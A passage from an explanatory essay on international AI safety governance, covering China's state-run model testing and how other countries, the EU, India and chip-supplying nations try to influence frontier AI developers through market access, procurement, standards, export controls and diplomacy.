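China can support an AI safety field without outside philanthropy. Its researchers work mainly at universities, state-backed laboratories and companies, and much of their funding comes from public research funds such as the National Natural Science Foundation of China. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a large state-backed institute, published a framework for managing frontier AI risks in 2025 with Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. The framework covers loss of control as well as biological and cyber misuse.

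The Chinese state also controls which models reach the public. Since 2023 it has required companies to complete a security assessment before offering many kinds of generative AI service, and the accompanying standard sets minimum scores on banks of test questions. Much of the testing concerns politically forbidden content. China has shown that a government can make testing a condition of release, but a model that passes might still help someone attack a power grid. The available article counts also don't show how much Chinese safety research deals with catastrophic risk.

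### Acting together

Few other governments could do alone what China does. Transformer describes most countries as "AI takers" that depend on decisions made in America and China. Lucia Velasco of Oxford University asks why an AI superpower would discuss national security with a country that develops no advanced AI. She proposes that a small group of leading countries and companies deal with the safety of advanced AI, and that a larger group discuss how to use AI for the public good.

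Others think that countries without leading AI companies have influence if they act together. These countries have customers the companies want, and some make equipment the companies cannot do without. They have at least five ways to exert influence, and the evidence for each is different.

Control over **market access** has the best record. In March 2023 Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company withdrew ChatGPT from the country. OpenAI restored it about a month later with age checks, clearer privacy notices and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. In March 2024 India's IT ministry went further, issuing an advisory that told companies to get permission before releasing unreliable or insufficiently tested models. It dropped the requirement about two weeks later, after start-ups and investors protested. The Italian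 regulator had a specific complaint and could impose large fines by law, while the legal force of the Indian advisory was unclear.

The European Union is the clearest case of countries jointly influencing AI developers. Its code of practice asks developers of the most advanced models to assess catastrophic risks from loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical and biological weapons. Meta refused to sign it, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025. None of those three is European, so the EU's 27 countries clearly had some influence over them. The code may have had little effect on these companies, because they already had their own safety policies, but the EU's AI Office can now check whether they follow those policies.

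Few other groups of countries could copy this, because the EU has about 450 million fairly rich consumers and a court that can enforce its laws. The African Union has far more people, but its AI strategy is not binding. Okolo and Raji count about 13 African countries with AI strategies or draft policies by July 2025, and bills were still before the legislatures of Kenya and Nigeria.

Governments can use **procurement** to set safety conditions for AI without passing a new law. India plans to approve a list of companies that may bid for national and state government AI projects, and it could require companies to pass safety tests to get on the list. That requirement would matter a good deal to a supplier of a pension chatbot, but it might have little effect on a company deciding whether to train a more dangerous model in San Francisco, unless many governments set the same condition.

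**Standards** are cheaper still. The ten-member network's guide could influence how companies everywhere test models, and even a small institute can contribute a good method. But no member has to follow the guide, and the companies may write standards first. Chaudhuri worries that they will, because Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed common standards among leading companies in democracies. Chaudhuri argues that India will have little influence in such discussions without its own test results.

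**Chip supply** gives a few countries much more power over AI than their AI companies do. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Japan and South Korea supply other essential equipment and parts. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of chipmaking equipment, which made it harder for China to produce advanced chips. Such restrictions can work, but both governments were acting with the United States and under pressure from it. They have not used the same power to demand safety tests from American companies, and the United States could retaliate if they did. India is a buyer, and its membership of Pax Silica, an American-led group on technology supply chains, may secure its own supply without letting it block other countries' supply.

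Diplomacy has produced promises more often than control. At the 2024 summit, which South Korea hosted with Britain, leading developers agreed to a series of safety-testing commitments. South Korea helped to secure these specific commitments despite having no company at the very front of the field, though it had a powerful co-host. The larger summits in Paris and New Delhi achieved less on catastrophic risk. Finlay (2026) reports in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* that all 193 UN member states set up a scientific panel of 40 researchers, which published its first assessment in July 2026. Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, wants the panel to work with the network of institutes. The panel gives researchers from poorer countries a formal role, but it cannot inspect models.

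When the United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents, India was not part of the talks. Shrivastava objected that other countries should help to shape the rules. India had already been negotiating with the United States, and Krishnan had said in July that it wanted access to Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic lets selected organisations use an advanced model to find weaknesses in important software. According to Prokerala's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026), he thought existing models could handle 60–70% of the planned tests on India's critical systems. For the rest, India needed the agreement of Anthropic and, apparently, the US government.
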